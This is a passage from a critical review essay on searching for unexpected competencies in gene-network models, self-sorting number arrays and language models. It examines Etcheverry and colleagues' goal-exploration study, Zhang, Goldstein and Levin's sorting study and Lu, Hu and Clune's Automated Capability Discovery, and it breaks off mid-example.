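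The same filter may have put goal exploration at a disadvantage. If a network has many end states but 50 random starts reveal only a few of them, the filter removes it, although it would have been an ideal test of the method. The 432 systems also overlap a good deal, because they come from only 30 networks. A model with ten molecules has 45 possible pairs, so one model can supply many systems, and a few large models may account for much of the average.

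Some of the variety may also be unremarkable, as in the binding reaction. That reaction ends with more of everything when it starts with more of everything, which few people would call an ability. One of the models is a small metabolic pathway that has a single steady state if certain concentrations stay fixed. When Etcheverry and colleagues let those concentrations vary, the pathway had a spectrum of end states. A fixed concentration acts like an unlimited supply. Without that supply, the end state can depend on how much material was there at the start. The study doesn't separate this kind of variety from the kind in the switch, where the same molecules settle into distinct patterns.

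### Disturbing the networks

The first stage measures *versatility*, the capacity to reach different end states under different interventions. The second measures *robustness*, the capacity to reach the same end state despite disturbances. Etcheverry and colleagues borrowed the idea for the second stage from research on animal navigation, in which biologists move an animal off its route or put a barrier in its way. They used three kinds of disturbance:

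- Noise changes the molecules' levels by small random amounts every few seconds.
- A push suddenly shifts the levels of the two observed molecules.
- A wall is a barrier in the plane formed by those two levels, placed where the undisturbed run would have passed. It acts as a force field that changes the speed at which the levels move towards or away from it.

The program scaled each disturbance to the original run. A push, for example, was 5%, 10% or 15% of that run's extent, and each repeat received one to three pushes. For each system, the researchers selected a varied tenth of the first-stage runs. They repeated each selected run three times under each of 18 settings (six for each kind of disturbance), with disturbances drawn at random each time. If the selection came from 450 runs, that makes 45 × 54 = 2,430 repeats per system, or about a million in all.

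The *sensitivity* of an end state is the average distance by which the disturbances displaced it, relative to the size of the original run:

s = (1/P) · Σ ‖z′ₚ − z‖ / L.

Here z is the original end state, z′ₚ is the end state after disturbance p, P is the number of disturbances and L is the extent of the original run in the plane of the two observed levels. A sensitivity of 0 means the network always ended in the same place.

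The two small networks above have very different sensitivities. For simplicity, let L be the straight-line distance from start to end. In the binding reaction, a run from (2, 2, 0) takes a and b from (2, 2) to (1, 1), so L is 1.41. A push of 10% of L adds 0.14 to a, and the reaction then settles at about (1.10, 0.95), which gives a sensitivity of 0.075. The extra protein never goes away, so the reaction cannot return to its old end state.

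After the switch has settled, it recovers completely from a 10% push, so its sensitivity is 0. But if it starts at (1.1, 1.0), where the two proteins are almost equal, a 10% push that raises y at the start puts y ahead. The network then ends in the opposite state, with a sensitivity of about 1.8.

In equations like these, the current levels alone determine what happens next, so a push has the same effect as restarting the network from the pushed levels. The push test therefore checks whether neighbouring starting points share an end state. A versatile network needs some starting points to lead to different end states, but it can also be robust if large groups of neighbouring starting points share each end state, as in the switch. If the end state shifts a little with every change in the starting levels, a more versatile network is less robust.

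Etcheverry and colleagues describe the median sensitivity as relatively low for all three kinds of disturbance, which they take as a sign that the networks may be robust as well as versatile. But the disturbances were small. A network that stayed fully displaced after a single 10% push would score only about 0.1, so a low sensitivity to pushes is evidence of robustness only if it is well below the size of the push.

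The individual examples are more convincing. In one system, the two levels followed a path with several loops and detours, and after many different pushes they returned to that path and reached the original end state. Another system also followed a complicated path, and walls barely affected it. A network that merely stayed displaced would not behave like this. There were also clear failures. Noise easily deflected one system from its end state. After a push, another usually followed a path roughly parallel to the original one and ended somewhere else.

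### Comparing organisms and random networks

The researchers then grouped the networks by organism, with a "generic" group for processes that aren't specific to any species. Because a network's true versatility is unknown, they estimated it from the area that goal exploration covered.

| Group | Mean versatility |
|---|---|
| Human | 0.238 |
| Generic | 0.228 |
| Amphibian | 0.169 |
| Rodent | 0.163 |
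| Bacteria | 0.136 |
| Plant | 0.117 |
| Random networks | below 0.026 |

These figures appear to be fractions of the area of a square 1.1 units wide, which is one unit plus a margin of 0.05 on each side for circles at the edge. One circle covers π × 0.05²/1.1², or about 0.0065, of that area, so a versatility of 0.238 requires at least 37 distinct end states.

Etcheverry and colleagues ask whether versatile molecular networks contribute to the versatility of whole organisms, but warn that their database is too small to represent the true distribution across these groups. In the reviews published with the paper, a reviewer pointed out that the plant and slime mould groups contain one network each. The plant average therefore covers several pairs of molecules from a single network.

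A second comparison counted only the end states that networks reached despite walls. Generic networks generally had the best combination of versatility and robustness, although bacterial networks robustly reached more end states when the criteria were demanding. The slime mould network reached very diverse end states, but this diversity fell quickly when only those reached despite walls counted. These comparisons rest on the same small groups.

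The difference in versatility between biological and random networks looks much larger than the differences between organisms. The researchers generated 300 networks with about the same numbers of molecules and connections as the biological ones, but with random rules for how the molecules influence each other. They suggested that versatility might be a common feature of networks shaped by evolution.

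However, 0.026 is a calculated upper limit. None of the random networks passed the filter that required more than four occupied cells. Etcheverry and colleagues therefore took the most versatile of those that passed the other filters and calculated the largest area that four end states could cover, which is 4 × 0.0065 = 0.026. The biological systems had all passed the filter, so a gap between the two groups was guaranteed.

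The failure of all 300 random networks is still informative, but evolution may not be the reason for it. The researchers note that the type of equation they used for the random networks limits how varied the networks' behaviour can be. In that equation, every molecule's level decays towards a value set by the current levels of the others, as in the switch. The equation has no conserved totals like those in the binding reaction, so nothing obvious would produce a continuous range of end states. A fairer comparison would keep the equations of each biological model and randomise only the strengths of its reactions.

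### The RKIP-ERK pathway

The most detailed example is a ten-molecule model of how the protein RKIP affects ERK, a protein that helps pass growth signals through the cell. The descriptor consisted of the final levels of ERK and of a complex containing RKIP. Most starting levels led to end states with almost no ERK, and random search used most of its budget on these end states. Goal exploration also found other kinds of end state, including some with far more ERK.

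A clustering program sorted the end states from goal exploration into four groups and those from random search into two. A reviewer objected that the program focuses on dense clusters and so understates how widely the random results were scattered. The researchers replied in print that the plot was meant to give an intuition for redundancy and that their area measurements already quantified the difference. The number of clusters is therefore weak evidence by itself.

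The researchers also drew an "energy landscape" of the pathway, in which frequently visited states appear as valleys. If P is the fraction of recorded states that fall at a given point, the height there is U = −ln P. A point with 10% of the recorded states has a height of 2.3, and a point with 1% has a height of 4.6. The landscape based on goal exploration had a wide valley that the one based on random search lacked.

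The valley shows that the pathway can reach those states, but its depth is weak evidence of how often a cell would do so, because the explorer selectively returned to regions that random starts rarely reach. A reviewer raised a related problem with a third landscape. It was drawn from the disturbed runs, so it reflects the disturbances as well as the pathway. The researchers agreed but considered that effect worth studying.

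High ERK combined with low RKIP often accompanies tumour development, so the researchers labelled one region of end states "disease" and another "healthy". Of the ten most robust runs, all with an average sensitivity below 0.05, six ended in the disease region. In these six, RKIP rose past a certain level before the network moved to the disease region. Etcheverry and colleagues suggest that this rise might help predict tumour development, though they had no patient or cell data to test this.

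They then looked for a temporary stimulus that would move the network from the disease states to the healthy region. The stimulus held the activated form of the protein MEK at ten successive levels for ten seconds each. A random search found a series of levels that moved all six disease states into or close to the healthy region, even under noise, pushes and walls. The network stayed there after the stimulus ended.

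The reviewer asked what the catalogue of end states had contributed, since an ordinary optimiser might have found the stimulus. The researchers replied that without the catalogue they would not have known which disease states existed or where to start. It is reasonable to use exploration to find the problem and optimisation to solve it. But the researchers used the same six states to choose the stimulus and to judge it, so the test doesn't show whether it would work on other disease states.

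Holding one form of a protein at a set level can also add or remove protein in a model that otherwise conserves it, and the change in the total persists after the stimulus ends. A drug that blocks the protein's activity wouldn't necessarily have this effect, so the lasting change in the simulation may depend on something that a treatment could not easily reproduce.

### Searching for oscillators

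In the last experiment, the explorer could change the network as well as its starting levels. It searched for three-gene circuits in which the first gene's activity oscillated. Each circuit had 15 adjustable numbers: nine strengths of influence between the genes, three thresholds and three starting levels. The descriptor was the frequency spectrum of the first gene's activity, a list of how strongly it varied at each frequency.

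Etcheverry and colleagues chose one target oscillation, with a particular amplitude, frequency and average level, and gave each of four methods 5,000 trials.

| Method | What it aimed for | Oscillating circuits found |
|---|---|---|
| Goal exploration | varied frequency spectra | 1,167 |
| Random search | nothing | 42 |
| Evolutionary algorithm (CMA-ES) | the target oscillation | 1 |
| Gradient descent | the target oscillation | 0 |

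Goal exploration found about 28 times as many oscillators as random search. Many of the 1,167 may be slight variations of one another, because a small change to an oscillating circuit often gives another oscillating circuit. But goal exploration also covered much more of the range of possible amplitudes, frequencies and average levels. Its collection included circuits close to the target, although that target had never been one of its goals.

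The two optimisers failed because their score favoured a flat line over a wave of the wrong frequency. They minimised the average squared difference between the gene's activity and the target, a wave of amplitude A. A flat line at the right average level has an error of A²/2, while a wave with the right amplitude and average level but a different frequency has an error of A². Unless a circuit already oscillates at nearly the right frequency, weakening the oscillation improves the score, so both optimisers ended up with an almost flat line.

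This is a good demonstration of the problem with deceptive rewards, but a weak comparison between methods. Gradient descent started from only one random circuit, and would have had a better chance if restarted from many. The researchers tried a few settings of the evolutionary algorithm, with similar results. They could also have made the reward less deceptive by scoring the frequency spectrum directly. Counting oscillators also favours methods designed to find variety over methods designed to find one good answer.

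Gradient descent was useful once another method had found a suitable starting point. The researchers took the best circuits from goal exploration and from random search and refined each with up to 100 steps of gradient descent, which brought them closer to the target. Even 42 oscillators were therefore enough to provide a usable starting point.

This experiment, unlike the search of the 30 models, built a new circuit in almost every trial. Its results therefore show what circuits of this type can do, but they don't reveal a hidden ability in any one circuit.

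### What changed in peer review

*eLife* publishes its reviewers' comments and a short assessment of the evidence with each paper. In the first assessment, in February 2024, the journal called the evidence for some parts "still incomplete" and asked for systematic comparison with other methods and with known answers. In the final one, it rated the evidence for the method "solid", one step above "incomplete" on its six-step scale.

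One reviewer's main concern was that random search is a weak baseline, because beating it doesn't show that a method finds a network's true end states or how many it misses. The researchers answered that the end states of complex networks are unknown, which is why they need a search. They added a check on two simple models whose end states other researchers had worked out. One was the metabolic pathway with its concentrations fixed, and the other was a model of insulin and glucose with one healthy and one diabetic steady state. Goal exploration found all three known states across the two models.

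This shows that the simulations and the search work correctly, but the test is easy because, as the researchers say, any valid starting point in the metabolic pathway leads to its single steady state. To estimate how much the method misses, they would need a network with many known end states, some of them hard to reach. Alternatively, as the reviewer had suggested, they could calculate the stable states from the equations wherever possible and compare them with the search results.

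The second reviewer found the evidence convincing in the first half of the paper, on reachable states and robustness, but incomplete in the second half, which covers the landscape, the comparison of organisms, the disease stimulus and the oscillators. The researchers describe these later applications as preliminary. They added the evolutionary algorithm in response to a request for stronger competitors, but the reviewer's overall view did not change after the revision.

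### What simulation leaves open

All these results come from simulations. Etcheverry and colleagues acknowledge that a model, or the program that solves its equations, may behave in ways that no cell does, especially at unusual levels. The search is well suited to finding such errors because it seeks out rare behaviour. The team suggests using it to test models, so that researchers can correct a model that reaches an implausible end state.

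Starting levels in this search could be 20 times the highest in a model's standard run, so unusual levels were common. In the RKIP-ERK pathway, ERK ended the standard run at about 0.6. According to the researchers' first reply to the reviewers, some runs found by goal exploration reached about 300 micromolar, roughly 500 times as much if both figures use the same units. For nine models, the researchers also let molecules vary that the original studies had held constant. They consider this more realistic, but the original studies hadn't examined those conditions.

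The models also represent each network in isolation, whereas a living cell constantly makes and breaks down protein, which could remove much of the variety. If cells produced A and B at a steady rate and broke down all three forms equally, the totals in the binding reaction would settle at fixed values, and every starting point would eventually lead to the same end state. This problem doesn't affect the switch's two end states, because its equations already include production and decay.

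The researchers propose running the search directly on networks in the laboratory, using only interventions and disturbances that an experimenter can apply. Setting ten protein levels independently would be difficult, and a wall has no obvious equivalent in a cell. A smaller first test would be to take one robust end state that goal exploration found and random search missed, bring cells as close as possible to the starting levels that led to it, and measure whether they settle into that end state.

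## When a behaviour counts as a competence

A goal exploration run ends with a list of outcomes that the subject system reached. Each entry records only that something happened once, which is not enough to establish an ability. A researcher can make at least four different claims about a behaviour, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it means | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | the system once did X | a record good enough to rule out a measurement error |
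| Control | someone can make the system do X | an intervention that produces X repeatedly, and more often than other interventions do |
| Competence | the system does X reliably under new conditions | fresh trials with disturbances that played no part in finding the behaviour |
| Pursuit | the system pursues X | actions that change to suit the obstacle, and a target that an experimenter can alter separately from the rest of the system |

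A system has a competence for X over a range of conditions D if it produces X at or above a stated rate under every condition in D. Someone who claims a competence should therefore state X, D and the rate. Reliability is not enough, because even a brick reliably keeps its shape in a noisy room. There should also be a comparable system that fails to produce X under the same conditions.

The claims mostly get harder to establish from top to bottom, but a later claim doesn't always imply the earlier ones. A heart beats reliably even if nobody knows how to start one, so there can be competence without control. There can also be pursuit without competence, as when a kitten chases birds but never catches one.

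### A marble, a thermostat and a lucky answer

A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push. If the bowl is 5 cm deep and we ignore friction, the marble returns after any push that sets it rolling slower than about 0.84 metres per second. It passes the test for competence within that range, but a marble on a flat table fails, so the competence belongs to the marble and bowl together.

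However, the marble shows little sign of pursuing the bottom of the bowl. If we glue a low ridge around the bottom, a marble released just outside the ridge stops there, even if the ridge has a gap on the far side. We can give the marble a new target only by tilting or reshaping the bowl, and the bowl's slope is also what moves the marble.

A thermostat's control of room temperature counts as a competence because the thermostat adjusts its action to keep the outcome the same, and because turning the dial changes the target without altering the heater. Suppose a heater can keep a room up to 25°C warmer than the air outside, and the thermostat is set to 20°C. The heater runs 80% of the time when it is 0°C outside and 40% of the time when it is 10°C. A heater fixed at 80% would let the room reach 30°C on the warmer day. The competence ends at −5°C outside, where the heater is running all the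 time and cannot add more heat.

A thermostat therefore passes both tests for pursuit, in a minimal sense that involves no foresight or desire. It regulates its sensor's reading, which normally matches the temperature of the room. If someone puts a lamp beside the sensor, the heater switches off and the room gets cold. A test can't show which of two quantities a system pursues if they always match during the test.

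*Frequently Asked Questions*, a page from the biologist Michael Levin's lab at Tufts University, defines an agent as a system that takes measurements, compares them with a setpoint and tries to reduce the difference. The thermostat fits this definition. The same page attributes tiny "nano-goals" even to bowling balls, and gives the example of a roller coaster, where the engineer must get the car up the hill but can rely on it to go down by itself. On this view, the marble is very slightly goal-directed.

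Suppose a language model solves a puzzle once in fifty tries. This establishes occurrence, provided the answer was marked correctly, but the rate remains uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05% to about 11%. The interpretation also depends on how easily the answer could be guessed. If the puzzle has four possible answers, random guessing would get about twelve right, so one is a poor result. If the answer is a six-digit code, fifty random guesses would have only a 1 in 20,000 chance of including it, so the model probably has some relevant ability, although it rarely succeeds.

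Such a model may still be part of a reliable system. If its true success rate is 2% and tries are independent, 228 tries have a 99% chance of including a correct answer, which a program that checks answers could pick out. The model and the checker together would have a competence for this puzzle that the model alone lacks. To show a competence for puzzles of this kind, the researcher would need to test the system on new ones.

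### Numbers that sort themselves

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for unexpected competencies in some of the simplest programs that computer scientists study. A sorting algorithm puts a list of numbers in order. Normally one central procedure moves all the numbers. In this study each number ran its own rule and moved itself, loosely as cells do when they arrange themselves into a body. The researchers adapted three standard algorithms:

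- Under Bubble, an element compares itself with its left and right neighbours and swaps with either if the two are in the wrong order.
- Under Insertion, an element swaps with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, but only once everything to its left is in order.
- Under Selection, an element aims for a particular position, at first the far left. It swaps with the element there if that element is larger, however far away it is. Otherwise it shifts its aim one place to the right.

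The researchers chose the conditions and measurements themselves, without using an explorer, and ran each experiment 100 times, mostly on arrays of 100 elements.

All three self-sorting versions sorted the arrays. Bubble and Insertion took about as many swaps as the traditional algorithms, while Selection took about 11 times as many. If comparisons also count as steps, the self-sorting versions of Bubble and Insertion took fewer steps than the traditional ones, by factors of about 1.5 and 2 respectively.

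Zhang and colleagues then made some elements defective. A movable defective element never starts a swap, but others can swap with it. An immovable one stays where it is. The researchers counted an error wherever an element in the final array was smaller than its left neighbour. Self-sorting arrays ended with fewer errors than arrays under central control, for all three algorithms and both kinds of defect.

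| Rule and defect | 1 stuck | 2 stuck | 3 stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble, movable | 0 | 0.8 | 2.64 |
| Selection, movable | 2.24 | 4.36 | 13.24 |
| Bubble, immovable | 1.91 | 3.72 | 5.37 |
| Selection, immovable | 1.0 | 1.96 | 2.91 |

The figures for immovable elements look similar, but the results behind them are very different. Selection elements can jump past an obstacle. We would expect one error per stuck element if everything else ended up in order, and getting the other elements in order despite the stuck ones is a real competence that nobody wrote into the rule.

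Bubble elements can't cross an immovable neighbour, so the array ends as two separately sorted stretches. The array 5 7 9 4 1 2 8, with the 4 stuck, has only two errors by this count, yet 12 of its 21 pairs are in the wrong order. With one immovable element at a random place among 100, sorting the two stretches separately would give an average of 1.90 errors, almost exactly what the researchers measured. A low error count here doesn't mean the array got around the defect.

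### Measuring delayed gratification

The study's boldest claim about single-rule arrays concerns *delayed gratification*, temporarily moving away from a goal to get closer to it later. Zhang and colleagues take the idea from the psychologist William James. Two magnets separated by a piece of wood stay pressed against it, whereas people separated by a wall will look for a way around.

The researchers tracked "sortedness", the percentage of elements that follow the right order. Whenever it fell and then rose, they divided the rise by the fall. For example, if sortedness drops from 60% to 56% and then climbs to 66%, the ratio is 10/4, or 2.5.

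The sorting study used two baselines. The first was the traditional version of each algorithm. Self-sorting Bubble scored 0.16 higher than traditional Bubble, the two versions of Insertion scored about the same, and self-sorting Selection scored 2.77 lower than traditional Selection. The second baseline was the same rule with no stuck elements. A process that wanders at random also moves backwards at times, so the researchers checked whether backtracking increased with the number of stuck elements.

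| Self-sorting rule | None stuck | 1 stuck | 2 stuck | 3 stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Insertion | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.19 |

Selection showed no clear trend. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Bubble and Insertion backtrack in a way that depends on context.

But most of the effect is present without any obstacle (0.24 of the 0.37 for Bubble, and 1.10 of the 1.19 for Insertion). Traditional Selection had the highest scores, although it is a fixed central procedure that nobody would call patient.

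The backtracking may also come from the way the researchers measured progress. In the array 3 4 1 2, only the 1 is smaller than its left neighbour. When a Bubble element swaps the 4 and the 1, the array becomes 3 1 4 2. Two elements are now smaller than their left neighbours, so by this measure the array seems to have moved away from its goal. But the number of pairs in the wrong order, adjacent or not, has fallen from four to three.

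Bubble and Insertion only swap neighbours that are in the wrong order, and each swap removes exactly one wrongly ordered pair. The number of wrongly ordered pairs therefore never rises under either rule, with or without stuck elements, and any apparent backward step comes from measuring progress differently. A random array of 100 numbers has 2,475 wrongly ordered pairs on average, and the self-sorting arrays took an average of 2,449 swaps under Bubble and 2,483 under Insertion.

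The rise in the ratio with more stuck elements still needs an explanation. Stuck elements change which swaps are possible and their order, and this alone could make the dips in sortedness larger or smaller, without any response to the obstacle. One check would be to compare arrays where backtracking leads past a stuck element with arrays where it doesn't. If backtracking is equally common in both, it isn't a way of getting around obstacles.

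### Clustering in mixed arrays

Because every element runs its own rule, one array can contain several rules. Zhang and colleagues assigned the rules at random and found that mixed arrays still sorted themselves completely. They also measured how often neighbouring elements followed the same rule. This value began at 0.5, as expected for two rules assigned at random, and rose during sorting, although no element can detect another's rule. It ended near 0.5 again because the final order depends only on the numbers.

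The fair comparison is with a control whose elements carried two labels but ran identical rules. The value fluctuates during any run, so it peaks above 0.5 even in the control.

| Labels | Peak, identical rules | Peak, different rules | When the second peak occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and Selection | 0.65 | 0.72 | 42% of the way through |
| Bubble and Insertion | 0.61 | 0.65 | 21% |
| Selection and Insertion | 0.57 | 0.69 | 19% |

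The excess over the control is between 0.04 and 0.12. An array of 100 has 99 neighbouring pairs, so this is roughly 4 to 12 extra matches. The researchers report that the difference is statistically significant, but it is much smaller than the rise from 0.5. A mix of all three rules peaked at 0.62, but they give no separate control for it.

Zhang and colleagues first suspected that the rules' different speeds caused the clustering. A small number that follows Selection can jump straight to the left end, while one that follows Bubble moves one place at a time, so the left end should contain more Selection elements for a while. They then let numbers repeat, with ten copies each of the values 1 to 10, so that sorting no longer forced the clusters apart. Clustering lasted to the end in the two mixes that included Selection, with average final values of 0.65 and 0.70. It did not last in the mix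 of Bubble and Insertion, which are about equally fast. They accept that speed can explain this pattern.

Their discussion nevertheless describes the elements as acting as though they had "a strong affinity for each other", and suggests that such behaviours can aim for a specific value, such as 0.69. The experiments don't test for an aim. One test would be to start arrays with repeated numbers at a clustering value of 0.3 or 0.9 and see whether they end near 0.69. Even if they did, this would only show that 0.69 is a stable end value, like the bottom of the bowl.

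In a last experiment, half of the elements sorted upwards and half downwards. The arrays all started with a sortedness of about 50% and ended at about 74% when Bubble sorted upwards against Insertion, 42.5% when Selection sorted upwards against Bubble, and about 38% when Insertion sorted upwards against Selection. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a conflict between local goals that reaches an equilibrium.

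### Is the place on a scale of agency an empirical matter?

Zhang and colleagues say a system has a goal if there is a state it can reach, at least to some degree, despite various obstacles. Of the four claims, this definition matches competence, and it doesn't require pursuit. Etcheverry and colleagues define the goal states of gene networks similarly but add that the network "expends effort" to reach them. Their disturbance tests measured where the networks ended up, not effort, so they are also tests of competence.

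Levin argues that researchers can tell how much agency a system has only by trying tools from different sciences and seeing which ones work, not by inspecting its parts or settling on a definition in advance. According to Levin Lab, crediting a system with some level of cognition means saying which methods are good for predicting and controlling it. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin gives the example of an orthopaedic surgeon, who should think of your body as a machine, and a psychotherapist, who should not.

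The best argument for this view is that a higher-level description can lead to discoveries even when the lower-level one is complete. Levin Lab gives the example of the Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose simple, fully known rules let anyone compute its future cell by cell. But people with no concept of a "glider", a small pattern that travels across the grid, would never have thought of building computers out of streams of gliders. Describing tissue in terms of goals could help biologists in the same way. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which tadpoles with scrambled facial features rearranged them into the normal positions as they became frogs. A biologist who expects the tissue to correct its layout will try different interventions from one who expects it to follow fixed movements.

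Levin Lab also points out that every person develops gradually from a single cell, and that nobody can name the moment when goals appear. This is a good argument against a sharp boundary, but a weaker one for attributing goals to bowling balls. There is no exact moment when a child becomes tall either, but that doesn't mean a newborn is slightly tall.

The deflationary reading describes the same experiments without the language of goals. On this reading, a robust end state is an attractor, a state to which a system returns from a range of nearby states. Delayed gratification is a dip in one chosen statistic, and clustering results from two speeds. If this description predicts everything that the language of goals predicts, that language adds nothing and leads people to expect planning or preference where there is none. The sorting study gives this reading considerable support, since the backtracking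 of Bubble and Insertion disappears entirely under a simple count of wrongly ordered pairs.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no magic here" and that everything follows from the rules. They also describe their elements' algorithms as "purely open-loop with no feedback", meaning no step checks whether an action had the desired effect. This fits poorly with Levin Lab's own account, which defines an agent by a feedback loop. On that account, open-loop emergence, in which simple rules reliably produce complex results, does not call for concepts from cognitive science.

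There is little published criticism of the sorting study itself. *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, a forum post by vladiim from March 2026, relays an objection from the podcaster Brett Hall. He argues that once every element acts for itself, the study is of a system of interacting agents rather than the familiar algorithm, and that researchers have known since the 1970s that such systems can produce surprising patterns. This is a fair criticism of the word "classical" in the study's title. vladiim adds that agents with different strategies will "of course" separate, but that is easier to say after seeing the results, and agents following Bubble and Insertion sort barely separated.

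Other critics address the wider programme. *Biological agency*, a paper on evolutionary biology, examines the claim that neither physiological and developmental mechanisms nor natural selection can explain the agency of organisms. It calls this claim theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. Levin makes a different claim. He agrees that physics underlies everything and defends agency as a useful level of description.

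Jaeger (2023) objects from the opposite direction. He takes the agency of living things seriously but considers true agency in artificial systems extremely unlikely, which leaves no continuous scale from machines to organisms. Footnotes2Plato's *Some Philosophical Implications of Michael Levin's New Paradigm Biology* (2024) mentions a "caustic critique" of Levin's work on Jaeger's blog. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, base agency on hierarchical structure and control, so a researcher using their account would have to examine how a system is organised as well as what it does.

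More generally, whether a behaviour counts as a competence may depend on who is asking. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find problems with detecting goals from behaviour and from a system's internal states, and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Levin Lab largely agrees, and says that competency has no unique, correct value. On this view, calling a system's place on the scale "empirical" can only mean that experiments show which description works better for a given purpose, not that they reveal its true place.

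### Experiments that could separate the readings

Two teams can make that comparison fairly if they receive the same records of a system and the same budget for further experiments. One team describes the system by its goals, and the other by its equations or by statistics. Both then predict how the system will respond to disturbances that a third party has chosen in advance. The goal description is justified if it predicts better, or equally well from much less data. For a marble, "it seeks the bottom" and "it rolls downhill" give the same predictions, so describing the marble by a goal would add nothing.

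The deflationary reading is convincing when some quantity falls at every step, as the count of wrongly ordered pairs does, and that quantity is simple and can be written down without first watching where the system goes. Finding such a quantity is not enough by itself, because mathematicians have proved that one exists whenever a system described by smooth equations settles stably into an end state. A faithful model of a homing pigeon might therefore have one too.

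A second kind of experiment changes only the target. Levin Lab reports that it has altered the body plan that groups of cells build towards without changing their genes. If cells with an altered target also repair later injuries according to the new plan, the target is a separate part of the system, like the setting on a thermostat. A researcher could test a gene network in the same way, by checking whether a brief stimulus changes which end state the network returns to after many different later disturbances, and whether a second stimulus restores the old end state. An ordinary switch between two attractors would also pass this test, so stronger evidence would be a target that the experimenter can set to many values, including ones the network has never reached.

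An easy experiment would settle whether a difference in speed is enough to produce the clustering. All the elements would run Bubble, but half of them would act half as often as the rest. If these arrays cluster as much as the mixed ones, the speed difference is enough. If they don't, the experimenter could slow the faster rule in a mixed array until both rules move elements equally quickly, and see whether any clustering remains.

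## How the idea is applied to language models

Language models are convenient subject systems because an experiment takes seconds and costs little, every conversation can start from the same state, and the explorer can intervene in plain English. Most searches use prompts, often in the form of tasks. Others change the model's *activations*, the numbers that the network computes while it processes a text. Neither method changes the weights, which were set in training, so these searches elicit abilities rather than train them.

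| Term | Search with tasks | Search inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | a prompt or task | a change to the activations |
| Outcome | the answer and its score | the altered answer, or altered activations further on |
| Behaviour descriptor | numbers that represent the text of the task and its result | the size or direction of the change |
| Goal space | tasks that someone can describe in words | often none |
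| History | an archive of tasks and results | the changes found so far |

Parts of the method don't carry over directly to language models. A robot's explorer can subtract one ball position from another, but tasks have no natural distance between them. The usual substitute is a text embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Similarity between texts is an imperfect measure of similarity between tasks. "Multiply 12 by 13" and "Multiply 738,291 by 640,557" look almost the same as text, yet a model may manage only the first. "Add 17 and 25" and a story about a grocer who has 17 apples and buys 25 more look quite different but need the same sum. The explorer also can't add a little random noise to a prompt, so it usually uses a language model to write a variation.

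Outcomes are also harder to measure in language models. A camera can record where a ball stopped, but the judge of a legal argument or a short story is often another language model, which may have the same blind spots as the model being studied.

### Automated Capability Discovery

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, used one language model to explore another, or to explore itself. They call the explorer the "scientist". The loop works as follows:

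1. The archive starts with a few trivial tasks, such as repeating the words "Hello, world!".
2. The explorer receives the code of an earlier task that the subject solved, along with summaries of other tasks, and writes a new task. Each task is a short Python program with two versions of the question, instructions and a scoring rule. The program checks the answer itself if only one is correct, and can otherwise ask GPT-4o to judge.
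3. The explorer sees how the subject did and revises the task, for up to five rounds, to correct mistakes or adjust the difficulty.
4. The program uses embeddings to find the five most similar tasks in the archive. GPT-4o compares them with the new task and rejects it unless it is "interestingly new".
5. The subject attempts the task five times, with 60% as the threshold for success. The archive keeps solved tasks as capabilities and unsolved ones as failures.

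Lu and colleagues ran this loop for 5,000 rounds with each of three pairs of models. The last column of the table combines the success rates for each group of tasks, weighted by size.

| Explorer | Subject | New tasks | Groups | Scored as solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 | 89% |
| GPT-4o | Llama3-8B | 1,395 | 27 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 | 90% |

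In the first run, GPT-4o served as explorer, subject, judge and novelty filter. Its tasks ranged from contract drafting, where it passed every task, to advanced mathematics, where it passed 55%. The run cost about $450, which the paper reports as roughly 10 cents per proposed task. That is about 34 cents for each task the filter kept.

About 20% of proposals still passed the novelty filter at the end. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the search had not exhausted GPT-4o's abilities. It could also mean only that new tasks can always be proposed, since two different tasks may test the same ability.

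Three shorter runs with different random seeds produced similar collections of tasks, which Lu and colleagues describe as a stable "capability signature" of the subject. But the signature depends heavily on the explorer. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as explorer, with GPT-4o still the subject, the tasks shifted towards quantum-inspired biology, invented languages and other interdisciplinary topics. They therefore suggest using several explorers together.

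They also paid people with experience of language models to check tasks from the first run, allowing up to two minutes for each. These raters judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on the answers matched the automatic ones with an F1 score of 0.86. If P is the share of automatically accepted answers that people also accept, and R is the share of answers accepted by people that the program also accepts, then

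F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

An F1 score of 0.86 is less impressive when most answers pass. If people accepted 75% of the answers, a judge that accepted everything would have a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 1, which also gives 0.86. A better test would measure how often people and the program agreed about failures. An earlier workshop version of the study, *Beyond Benchmarking*, reported an F1 of 0.9 for GPT-4o.

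Agreement was lower on tasks that the raters considered very difficult. As difficulty increased, the automatic success rate hardly changed, but the success rate judged by people fell steeply. The automatic judge may have been too lenient with hard tasks, or the raters may have needed more than two minutes.

All the models in the study date from 2024, and several generations have since replaced them. The individual results therefore matter mainly as a test of the method.

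### Checking the surprises by hand

Lu and colleagues first tried to find surprising results automatically. The raters called about 37% of results surprising, which was too many to be useful, and the model's own selection didn't match the researchers' judgement. So the researchers chose the paper's examples themselves, and several of these don't hold up.

In one spatial reasoning test reported as a success, GPT-4o was given three views of a solid object and had to describe the object. From the front, it has a square base, 4 units on each side, with a triangle 3 units high on top. From the side, it is a rectangle with a triangular top, 4 units wide and 5 units tall in all. From above, it is a 4 by 4 square. GPT-4o answered that the object was a square pyramid, 3 units high from base to apex, with a total height of 5.

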